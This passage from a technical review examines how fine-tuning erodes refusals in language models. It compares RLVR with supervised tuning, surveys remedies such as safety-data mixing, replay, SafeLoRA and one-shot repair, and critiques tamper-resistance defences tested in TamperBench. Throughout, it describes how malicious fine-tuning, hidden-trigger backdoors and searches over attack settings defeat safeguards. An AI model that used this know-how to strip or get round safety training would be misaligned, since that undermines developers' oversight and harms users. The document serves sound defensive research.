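where χ² measures how much training changes the probabilities of the paths. They set β to 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter one. With a penalty this weak, the ideal tuned model would take almost only the most successful paths. If the starting model took those paths 20% of the time, the limit would be √(1/0.2 − 1) = 2. Safety is a probability and can't change by more than 1, so the limit would rule nothing out.

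### RLVR and supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5

The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Cho and colleagues tested six RLVR models and two supervised ones, all based on Qwen2.5, on 1,418 harmful requests from five sets, and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the replies. The table shows combined results for the five sets and each model's accuracy on MATH500, a test of harder mathematics problems, as percentages before and after training.

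| Starting model | Training | Harmful replies | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0 to 28.6 | 64.6 to 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8 to 51.0 | 63.6 to 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8 to 39.4 | 63.6 to 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5 to 16.9 | 77.2 to 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5 to 15.2 | not reported |
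| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8 to 13.8 | 81.6 to 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8 to 25.0 | 81.6 to 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8 to 44.1 | 81.6 to 91.6 |

GRPO and REINFORCE++ are both algorithms for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Cho and colleagues report that the rate of harmful replies fell by 3.2 points on average after RLVR and rose by 24.8 after supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that RLVR maintains refusals.

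That conclusion is a little too strong, because RLVR did do a little damage in these experiments. The average fell only because of the two runs that started from Qwen2.5 Math 7B, which already gave harmful replies to most requests. In the other four runs, the rate rose by an average of 2.4 points. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the number of harmful replies rose from 139 to 196, an increase that chance in the choice of requests would not easily explain.

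The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is weaker still. Other teams trained the two supervised models on their own data, and those models improved far more. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, supervised training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 13.3% to 60.0% in one case and 53.3% in the other, while RLVR raised it only to 16.7%. The RLVR model may have kept its refusals because it hardly changed. The RLVR run that started from the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model is better evidence, since it gained almost 14 points on MATH500 while harmful replies rose by only 2.6 points. However, that model had received no dedicated refusal training, so it had fewer refusals to lose.

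If RLVR erodes refusals less than supervised fine-tuning, one plausible reason is that the model learns from its own answers. When Fraser and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a Llama model on its own answers, its compliance rate barely rose. An experiment could test this by training with both methods on the same problems and stopping at the same accuracy.

Reinforcement learning that rewards compliance removes refusals, as in Microsoft's single-prompt result, so the reward matters more than the algorithm. Latif and colleagues found large differences even among models trained with ordinary rewards. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench requests. Its developers also trained separate versions by applying reinforcement learning directly to that model. The rate was 10.3% for the version trained to follow instructions, 20.2% for a mixture of tasks,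 25.7% for code, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for general tasks. The training data differed along with the rewards, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Models tuned for reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a trace, before they give a final answer. In Latif and colleagues' tests, they were usually less safe than comparable models, even though one might expect the trace to help them recognise harmful requests.

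Olmo 3's Instruct and Think branches start from the same pretrained model. The finished Think model gave unsafe final answers to 7.6% of SORRY-Bench requests and 15.3% of AILuminate requests, compared with 3.9% and 9.8% for the finished Instruct model. After supervised tuning, the SORRY-Bench rates were already 8.9% for Think and 3.0% for Instruct, so reinforcement learning didn't create the gap. The branches also differ in their data and objectives, so reasoning training may not be the cause.

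VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 3B, gave unsafe final answers to 16.6% of 200 harmful requests, compared with 12.3% for Qwen2.5 3B. In a larger test, VibeThinker-3B had a recorded final answer for only 63.8% of AILuminate requests. Counting the rest as refusals would make it look much safer than it is.

Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison, because users can turn its reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Turning it on raised the rate of unsafe final answers at all four sizes tested:

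| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase for the largest model could be chance (p = 0.05). When Latif and colleagues also counted harmful content in the trace, the increases were larger, between 5.2 and 13.4 points. A trace can contain harmful help even when the final answer is a refusal, which matters if users can read the trace.

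Part of the apparent loss of refusals in a reasoning-tuned model may come from the way it answers rather than from fine-tuning's effect on its refusals. To separate the two, a tester should run the starting and tuned models in the same mode where possible, and judge the reasoning trace as well as the answer.

### Choices, evidence and confidence

The confidence ratings below apply to fine-tuning on benign data, except where the table mentions harmful data.

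| Choice | Evidence | Likely effect on refusals | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | Near ties on harmful data; 25.2% against 23.6% compliance after Alpaca at equal batch size | Little or none | High for harmful data, moderate for benign |
| Lower LoRA rank, or fewer layers | Rank 1 and the middle layers are enough to teach refusals | Unknown | Low |
| Lower learning rate | Compliance about halved at all four batch sizes | Preserves more | High for the direction, low for the cost to the task |
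| Larger batches | Compliance 7.5 to 12.2 points lower with batches of 128 than with 16 | Preserves somewhat more | Moderate |
| More epochs | Compliance fell in some studies and rose in others | Depends on the data and learning rate | Low |
| RLVR on mathematics or code | Small rises in four of six runs, falls in two | Little damage | Moderate |
| RLVR instead of supervised fine-tuning | Much smaller losses, but also much smaller gains in mathematics at 32 billion parameters | Possibly preserves more | Low |
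| Tuning for reasoning | Higher unsafe rates in Olmo 3 Think and VibeThinker | Some loss | Moderate for the loss, low for its cause |

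## Keeping and restoring refusals

Besides keeping the learning rate low, someone who controls the fine-tuning can add safety data, limit how training changes the model, or repair the model afterwards. Each of these three remedies has brought compliance with harmful requests back to its level before fine-tuning, or lower, in at least some experiments, but the strongest ones tend to make a model refuse harmless requests more often. Most also stop working when the person doing the fine-tuning wants to remove the refusals.

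The easiest remedy is to change only the system prompt. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that models kept more of their refusals when developers left the safety instruction out of the system prompt during fine-tuning and added it at deployment than when they used it at both stages. However, the protection depends on every later user keeping the instruction.

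### Mixing in safety data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained two LLaMA models and Falcon 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. To make the safety data, they took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe responses, most of them refusals. Adding a few hundred of these examples, about 3% of the training data, made the models substantially safer with little effect on standard tests of ability. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds.

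All three were pretrained models with no refusal training. The experiment therefore shows how few examples can teach a model to refuse while it learns to follow instructions, not how many an aligned model needs to keep its refusals.

Qi and colleagues tested that on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained it on 100 harmful examples together with 0, 10, 50 or 100 safety examples, and it then complied with 91.8%, 72.1%, 26.4% and 23.0% of harmful requests respectively. Adding 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca lowered the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%. The share of the damage that the safety data prevented is

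(rate without safety data − rate with it) / (rate without safety data − starting rate)

which gives

100 safety examples with harmful data: (91.8 − 23.0) / (91.8 − 1.8) = 76%

1,000 safety examples with Alpaca: (31.8 − 22.1) / (31.8 − 5.5) = 37%

The safety examples mixed with Alpaca prevented half as much of the damage as those mixed with the harmful examples, even though there were ten times as many of them. One likely reason is that they made up only about 2% of the data, compared with half in the harmful mix. Another is that the safety data closely resembled the harmful examples, while Alpaca's requests look quite different. Qi and colleagues used Bianchi and colleagues' safety questions, which came from the same Anthropic dataset as the harmful examples, so the two sets trained the model to respond in opposite ways to very similar requests.

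*Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) proposes a method called Paraphrase, which rewrites safety examples to look like the customer's own data. If the safety examples don't share the format of the task data, the model may learn to refuse in one format and comply in the other. A team that trains a model on support tickets can easily apply the method by writing some of its safety examples as support tickets.

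### Which safety examples to add

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested which safety examples were most useful. They used a set based on Bianchi and colleagues' data, which contains refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals, and ordinary answers to ordinary requests. With 50 examples of one kind at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus either random examples or refusals spread evenly over categories of harm. The table shows the percentage of disguised harmful requests that drew an unsafe reply, which was about 58% with no safety data.

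| Safety examples added | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 50.7 | 38.7 | 27.4 | 14.4 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Refusals spread over categories | 46.9 | 31.4 | 20.4 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 6.3 |

Reading across the rows, 150 well-chosen examples did about as much as 200 random ones. Choosing carefully was thus worth roughly a third more data, and by 500 examples the advantage was within the margin of error. The number of examples mattered far more than how the researchers chose them. (The paper's abstract credits a 41% reduction in harm to 0.05% additional data. That reduction matches a result with 100 examples, which is 0.5%.)

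Pham and colleagues found that adding more safety data also increased needless refusals on XSTest, while the safety gains shrank. *DataRx* (2026) reports the same trade-off for three aligned models fine-tuned on mathematics problems. In some cases, more safety data made models comply with more harmful requests, perhaps because the examples covered too few kinds of harm and the models overfitted to them. This is a reason to prefer more varied safety examples over a larger number of them.

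Selection may save more when the pool of safety data is very large. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes repairing reasoning models with 700 examples chosen from a pool of 40,000. Those 700 examples worked about as well as the full pool, while selection by Llama Guard needed 5,616 for a similar result. In specialised fields, someone also has to judge which answers are safe. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses a small set checked by clinicians to pick further examples from a larger pool. It keeps the ordinary medical data as a separate part of the mix so that choosing for safety doesn't narrow what the model learns about medicine.

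### Replay and distillation

In their experiment with three benign tasks in sequence, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared supervised replay with distillation by switching parts of one loss on and off:

loss = task loss + β × replay loss + α × distillation loss

The task loss is the standard supervised fine-tuning loss. The replay loss is the same formula applied to the safety examples, with written refusals and answers as targets. The distillation loss is the average squared difference between the logits of the model in training and those of the starting model on the same safety examples. Logits are the scores a model converts into probabilities for the next token. Setting β to 1 and α to 0 gives supervised replay, the reverse gives distillation, and setting both to 1 combines them.

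The 500 safety examples made up 9% of the mix for each task. Of these, 350 paired harmful requests with refusals, and 150 paired harmless requests that were worded to look harmful with helpful answers. The table shows percentages after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. OR-Bench-Hard, like XSTest, tests for over-refusal, so lower is better in every column.

| Model | Training | Harmful compliance | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard |
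|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Tasks only | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Supervised replay | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Distillation | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Tasks only | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Supervised replay | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
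| Llama 3 8B | Distillation | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Compared with the starting Mistral model, replay cut harmful compliance by 51.1 points and raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard by 53.4. Distillation cut harmful compliance by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. By these figures, both methods raised over-refusal by about one point for each point they cut from harmful compliance, although Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe distillation as having a much smaller downside. Replay's effects were about ten times as large in both directions.

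For a developer who has to fine-tune anyway, the relevant baseline is training on the tasks alone. Compared with that, replay cut harmful compliance by 68.6 points but raised over-refusal by 62.5, and distillation cut harmful compliance by 22.9 points but raised over-refusal by 14.2. Distillation therefore added somewhat less over-refusal per point of harmful compliance removed, but the model still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests.

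The choice is easier for Llama. Harmful compliance was 3.7 points lower with replay than with distillation, or about nine requests in 240, but the model refused a quarter of the safe XSTest questions after replay, compared with a twentieth after distillation. Distillation preserves the starting model's behaviour, so it suits a model that already refuses most harmful requests. However, it also left Llama refusing three-quarters of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, whereas these refusals had largely disappeared with training on the tasks alone. For a starting model like Mistral, which has few refusals to preserve, only replay made a large difference.

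Gemma 2 9B showed the same contrast in a single task order. It complied with 2.1% of harmful requests at the start, 15.4% after training on the tasks alone, 1.2% with replay and 2.1% with distillation. It refused 79.0% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts at the start, 91.6% with replay and 82.4% with distillation.

This over-refusal did not show in the task results. Mistral's final code-completion score, for instance, was between 53.2 and 54.1 under every kind of training. A team that checked only harmful requests and task performance would have seen no downside to replay.

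A larger share of harmless examples in the safety data may reduce over-refusal, but it may also increase harmful compliance. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral with both losses and raised the harmless share of the 500 examples from 30% to 50%, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 to 15 points and harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6. They tested this in only two task orders and always used 500 safety examples. A smaller set might have caused less over-refusal.

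The choice between the two methods may depend on access to the model. Replay only requires adding examples to a training file, so it works with a hosted service. Distillation requires the starting model's logits and a custom loss, so it is mainly for people who have the weights.

### Limiting how the model can change

SafeLoRA needs no safety data. It works on a LoRA update after training and uses the difference between an aligned model and its pretrained version as a guide to what alignment changed. For each weight matrix, it computes

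V = W_aligned − W_pretrained

P = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of V's entries. Multiplying an update ΔW by P keeps mainly the part that lies along directions in which alignment moved the weights. If ΔW and PΔW point in sufficiently different directions, SafeLoRA replaces ΔW with PΔW. Otherwise it leaves the update alone. A threshold on their cosine similarity decides which.

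P is not a true projection, because it scales with V. If alignment had changed a matrix half as much, P and the projected update would both be half as large. SafeLoRA can therefore protect refusals partly by shrinking the fine-tuning update. A useful control would be to shrink the original update by the same amount, without changing its direction, and measure how many refusals return.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also ran SafeLoRA in their experiments on benign tasks. Each method produced 20 versions of a model, one for each combination of LoRA setting and epoch. The table shows task accuracy followed by the rate of harmful replies, both as percentages. For ordinary LoRA, the table shows the most accurate version.

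| Model | Task | Ordinary LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mathematics | 35.8 / 11.2 | 32.7 / 7.2 | 31.1 / 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Mathematics | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Mathematics | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Science | 55.4 / 10.8 | 47.4 / 8.3 | 46.3 / 6.0 |
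| Llama 3.1 8B | Science | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | Science | 75.3 / 14.2 | 76.8 / 8.3 | 76.8 / 8.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Science | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

The last column overstates SafeLoRA's safety advantage because it shows the safest of 20 versions, while the ordinary LoRA results weren't selected that way. In a fairer comparison, between the most accurate version of each, SafeLoRA reduced harmful replies in six of the eight cases and increased them in two, both with 8-billion-parameter models trained on science. Accuracy fell in five cases, by up to eight points, and rose in three, all with Qwen models.

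Choosing the safest SafeLoRA version can lose most of what the model learned in fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B solved 45.9% of the mathematics problems before training and 68.5% after ordinary LoRA. The safest SafeLoRA version solved 49.7%, about a sixth of the gain. The most accurate version kept nearly all of the gain and gave fewer than half as many harmful replies as ordinary LoRA. Users of SafeLoRA should therefore try several thresholds and settings and measure task accuracy for each.

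Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried SafeLoRA and found that it can cause over-refusal. For Llama 3 8B, it lowered harmful compliance after the three tasks from 38.3% to 20.3%, but raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. For Mistral, the same threshold slightly raised harmful compliance. At the highest threshold, where SafeLoRA replaces every update, one Mistral model's harmful compliance fell from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the starting model's 52.1%. SafeLoRA may have preserved the refusals, or it may have undone most of the fine-tuning. Measuring task performance in these runs would have shown which, but they did not do so.

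SafeLoRA also needs the weights of the pretrained version, which some developers don't release. Other methods in this group have different requirements. According to Vishnubhotla and colleagues, SaLoRA preserves the model's activations on safety prompts, and AsFT restricts each training step. They note that the SafeLoRA and SaLoRA papers used different layers, training settings, harmful questions and judges, so the published results can't show which method works better.

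*RefusalGuard* limits changes to activations instead of weights. The method freezes the model and trains small modules that edit its activations as it reads a prompt. It first finds a set of directions associated with refusal in the starting model, then trains the modules with the loss

loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h is an activation before the edit, h′ is the same activation afterwards, and P keeps only the part of the change along the refusal directions. A larger λ penalises changes along those directions more heavily, but the modules can still change the activation freely in other directions.

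In the main test, after ordinary LoRA training on ten harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 70.5% of AdvBench requests and Gemma 2 9B with 69.0%. With RefusalGuard, the rates were 0.9% and 1.3%, but accuracy on three tests of general ability was 6 to 10 points lower than with ordinary LoRA. The two other safety methods had results in between on both measures, and the safer a method was, the lower its accuracy.

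The compliance rates probably make RefusalGuard look better than it is. The paper also reports harm ratings from 1 to 5, along with what appears to be the share of replies rated 5. For Llama on AdvBench, that share fell from 67% with LoRA to 21% with RefusalGuard, and the average rating with RefusalGuard was 1.85. The figures fit together if the other replies were nearly all clean refusals:

(1.85 − 0.21 × 5) / 0.79 = 1.01

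The model complied with fewer than 1% of the requests by one measure, even though a fifth of its replies received the highest harmfulness rating. Perhaps the model often refused and then helped anyway, or the judge gave high ratings to some refusals. Someone would have to read the replies to find out. RefusalGuard clearly reduced the damage, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

Supervised replay kept models refusing even though it rotated their refusal direction, which also raises a more basic doubt about protecting refusal directions.

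### Repair with a single example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored refusals after they had eroded, using one more short round of training. They trained the damaged model for ten epochs on a single safety example, consisting of a general request for help with wrongdoing and a one-line refusal. The table shows the harmful compliance rate, as a percentage of 330 requests, for two kinds of damage.

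| Model | Before | After 100 harmful examples | Repaired | After dialogue summaries | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 30.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 | 45.2 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 | 33.9 | 10.3 |

The repair worked equally well after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples and barely changed task scores. It also worked on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, which required at least ten examples. On Llama 2 7B, it took about a minute of computing time, while one rival method made the model equally safe but took nearly two and a half hours.

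The choice of repair example made some difference. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 7B complied with 95.2% of requests. Repairing it with an example about one specific kind of harm left the rate between 0.6% and 16.4%, while three general examples left it at 0.3% or less. Zhang and colleagues picked their example from 256 candidates with an automated search that used harmful requests and task data. The general examples look hand-written, which suggests that most teams could skip the search and try a few they write themselves.

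"Full recovery" in this paper means a return to the starting rate, so the repaired Mistral still complied with one request in six. All three models ended up below their starting rates, which may indicate over-refusal. In the replay experiment, a drop in Llama's harmful compliance from 5.8% to 1.2% was accompanied by a fivefold rise in needless refusals on XSTest. Zhang and colleagues did not run a similar test, but they report that a variant of their method made the model refuse harmless requests when the correction was too strong. Their unchanged scores on database queries and mathematics can't rule out over-refusal, since replay left task scores unchanged too.

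### Why one example can be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the low rank of the safety gradient. The gradient for one weight matrix is itself a matrix, which singular value decomposition writes as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

g = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece changes the matrix's output along a single direction u, and σ gives its size. The share of the gradient that the k largest pieces account for is

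(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

In four models, 20 pieces out of thousands accounted for 86% to 95%. The gradient from one general example also overlapped heavily with the average gradient from the whole safety set, scoring 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. If every refusal pushes the weights in nearly the same few directions, one refusal can replace hundreds. Under assumptions about the shape of the loss, the number of training steps needed provably depends on the number of important directions, not the size of the model.

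The experiments are more convincing than this explanation. For a matrix that processes each token separately, the gradient is a sum of one simple piece per token, so a 40-token example can't produce more than 40 pieces, whatever it teaches. Zhang and colleagues give these shares only for safety examples, and harmless examples of the same length might have similar shares. The proof covers how fast the model learns the training example, but it doesn't explain why learning one refusal should make the model refuse hundreds of other requests.

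Guo and colleagues' ten-example repair suggested a better explanation for that. The model may still recognise harmful requests and have lost only the habit of opening with a refusal, in which case it has little to relearn.

It is still odd that repair should need one example when prevention needs hundreds. Most of the difference disappears when the dose is counted in training instead of examples. By the earlier estimate for harmful data, the total push grows with epochs × examples / batch size. For 1,000 safety examples mixed into one epoch with batches of 128, and for one example repeated for ten epochs by itself, that factor is

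prevention: 1 × 1,000 / 128 = 7.8

repair: 10 × 1 / 1 = 10

At the same learning rate, the single example thus gets slightly more weight than the thousand.

Each safety example also changes the model more in a repair than in a mixture with task data. A damaged model assigns refusals a low probability, so training on them produces large updates, whereas safety examples do very little for an aligned model until its refusals have begun to weaken. In a mixture, the task data also counteracts the safety data until the last step, which doesn't happen in a repair.

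This account suggests that timing matters more than the number of examples, and that a few safety examples at the end of training might do as much as hundreds spread through it. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches with the same examples and the same over-refusal tests. The account also implies that a repair lasts only until the next round of fine-tuning, so a team that keeps fine-tuning its model would have to repair and retest it each time.

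### When the fine-tuner is the adversary

All of these remedies fail against someone who has downloaded the weights and wants to remove the refusals, because that person can leave out the safety data, set the penalty to zero and skip the repair. Qi and colleagues suggest that licences for open models could require safety data or a particular training loss, but they concede that such terms are hard to enforce against malicious users. Only defences that developers build in before release could help against these users.

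On a hosted service, by contrast, the provider can apply the remedy itself. Asking customers to add safety data or use a safe system prompt still does nothing to stop a hostile customer. It helps if the provider adds the safety data, though GPT-3.5 Turbo still complied with 23.0% of requests when there were as many safety examples as harmful ones. RefusalGuard has been tested against harmful data, but with only ten examples.

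Repair is the most promising option for a provider because it comes after everything the customer has contributed. Zhang and colleagues designed their repair method for this case and tested it against several hostile datasets, including one that paired the repair question itself with a harmful answer. Llama's compliance with harmful requests returned to 0% each time. However, they tested only fixed sets of requests, not a customer who searches the repaired model for jailbreaks.

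A provider also can't assume that a model that passes a test needs no repair. Qi and colleagues trained a model that complied with 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests but 63.3% of those containing a hidden trigger. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the repair completely removed this kind of behaviour from Llama and brought Mistral and Qwen slightly below their starting rates. The repair takes about a minute, so a provider could apply it to every tuned model, whatever the test result, if it turns out to cause little over-refusal.

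## Checking claims that a model resists fine-tuning

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals survive later training, a property called tamper resistance. Once a model's weights are published, only defenses built in before release can help. Hossain and colleagues tested some of these defenses in TamperBench. The best gave useful protection against a small amount of harmful data, but none withstood a determined attempt. Removing dangerous knowledge from the pretraining data has held up against much longer training. However, it does nothing to preserve refusals, and anyone who has the missing data may be able to restore the knowledge with little effort.

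### How the defences work

The most direct approach is to rehearse the attack. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method of this kind called TAR. During training, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful data, measures how well the copy has learned to comply, and adjusts the original so that a future copy would learn less. In simplified form, the training minimises

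loss = loss on ordinary data − λ × harmful loss of the attacked copy

The harmful loss is the usual fine-tuning loss on examples that pair a harmful request with a compliant answer, so it is high when the model is unlikely to comply. λ sets how much the rehearsal counts. Each rehearsal is a short training run, so the method takes a lot of compute, and the developer has to guess which attacks to rehearse.

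Circuit breaking disrupts the model's activations on harmful text instead. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who used it as a comparison in *Deep Ignorance*, trained LoRA adapters at several layers with two aims. The activations on harmless text should stay as they were, and those on harmful text should end up at right angles to the old ones. One way to write this is

loss = a × (change in activations on harmless text) + b × max(0, cosine similarity of new and old activations on harmful text)

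where a and b weight the two aims. If it works, whatever the later layers used to read from those activations is scrambled. A later method, CRL, extends this with contrastive learning, which pulls the activations for similar texts together and pushes those for different kinds of text apart.

Booster tries to make harmful examples less effective as training data. It simulates one small harmful step and penalises the amount by which that step would lower the harmful loss H:

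loss = safety loss + λ × [H(θ) − H(θ − ρ × g / ‖g‖)]

Here g is the gradient of H and ρ is the length of the step. For a small step the bracket is approximately ρ × ‖g‖, so the penalty shrinks the harmful gradient and harmful examples move the weights less. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same penalty but recalculates λ at every training step. λ drops to zero whenever ordinary safety training is already flattening the harmful loss fast enough.

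Refusal training makes compliant openings unlikely, and those unlikely openings produce the largest gradients with respect to the model's token scores. Damping the gradient therefore conflicts with the way refusals normally work. No defence can change this while the openings stay unlikely, so the gradient with respect to the weights can be small only if changing the weights barely changes the scores. The penalty checks this for one small step, so it doesn't guarantee anything about many steps or large ones.

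Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in what they call static defences, which are built in before release. Antibody therefore has a second stage that gives less weight to suspicious examples during the customer's fine-tuning. Only a company that runs a fine-tuning service can enforce that stage.

### The defences in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues first tested the five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, using weights that the defences' developers had published. After malicious fine-tuning, the undefended model had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.85 and a worst-case score of 0.88. The CRL version scored 0.85 and 0.87, so CRL made almost no difference.

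TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, to 0.76, but it also made the model much less capable. Before any tampering, the TAR version scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Of those 27 lost points, 8 came from answers in the wrong format and 19 from wrong answers. Part of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore just be poorer writing. TamperBench's limit on lost ability doesn't correct for this, because it compares each tampered model with its own untampered version, which the defence has already damaged.

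CRL looks better for people who fine-tune a published model for ordinary purposes. After benign fine-tuning, its average score was 0.26, about a quarter lower than the undefended model's 0.35, and it had kept its MMLU-Pro score.

The protection may not last through a longer run, though. When O'Brien and colleagues used Wikipedia text to fine-tune a model protected by ordinary circuit breaking, the protection quickly wore off. They measured suppressed knowledge of biology, not refusals, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

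Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to Qwen3 8B and to the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, using the default settings from the original papers. On the two post-trained models, four of the seven (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average score after malicious fine-tuning within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

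The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced ability the most. They cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, and malicious fine-tuning still brought the average harmfulness score to at least 0.70.

### Resistance is a claim about a dose

Several of these methods were designed to withstand milder attacks than TamperBench's full attack, so Hossain and colleagues also tested defences against their weakened fine-tuning, which used 64 steps and 2% harmful data. They tuned Booster and a variant of TAR against the most damaging weak attack they had found, then searched again for the most damaging attack on each tuned defence. Without the second search, a defence could do well merely by fitting one particular attack.

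The table shows the StrongREJECT scores for the three cases in which they report a clear improvement.

| Model | Defence | Weak dose, undefended | Weak dose, defended | Full-strength LoRA, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TAR variant | 0.39 | 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

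On Qwen3 8B, Booster prevented nearly all of the harm from the weak dose and practically none from the strong one. A paper that reported only one of these results could honestly call the model resistant or the defence useless, depending on which dose it reported.

The earlier estimate of how harmful examples add up suggests why this happens. If a defence cuts the effect of each example to a tenth, an attacker can cancel the benefit by training ten times as long. Booster might therefore give real protection to a provider that screens its customers' data and limits how long they can train. With open weights, the same defence only delays an attacker, usually briefly.

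Tuning the defences' settings also reduced the capability loss they caused in five of six cases. Booster lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 0.14 with its default settings and by 0.08 with tuned settings. The smaller drop is still nearly a fifth of the model's original score.

A claim of resistance needs to include at least the number of fine-tuning steps, the harmful share of the data and the final score. Intermediate scores are also useful. *TamperTest*, a testing framework for open-weight models, measures a model throughout fine-tuning and summarises its resistance in one number, the tamper resistance integral. This can distinguish a model that loses its resistance immediately from one that loses it near the end, which a single test after training can't do.

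The number of training settings that testers try also matters. If a defence fails in one out of every ten settings, a 40-setting search like TamperBench's would almost certainly find a failure, but a tester who tries only five at random would see none 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Developers who test their own defence with a few fixed attacks can easily miss its failures without meaning to mislead anyone.

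### Disputed durability tests

TAR's developers reported that attackers could not remove its safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning", and called it the first method to withstand the tests they considered. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then examined claims of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In several case studies, they found that small changes to the test altered how durable a safeguard appeared, and they cautioned against relying too heavily on these methods. Nguyen and colleagues cite the paper for a similar point, that a defence may work only under certain fine-tuning settings.

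Later researchers have mostly accepted the criticism. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate. They also cited two independent evaluations, including the one by Qi, Wei and colleagues, which found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. TamperBench similarly found that TAR made the model slightly more resistant but much less capable.

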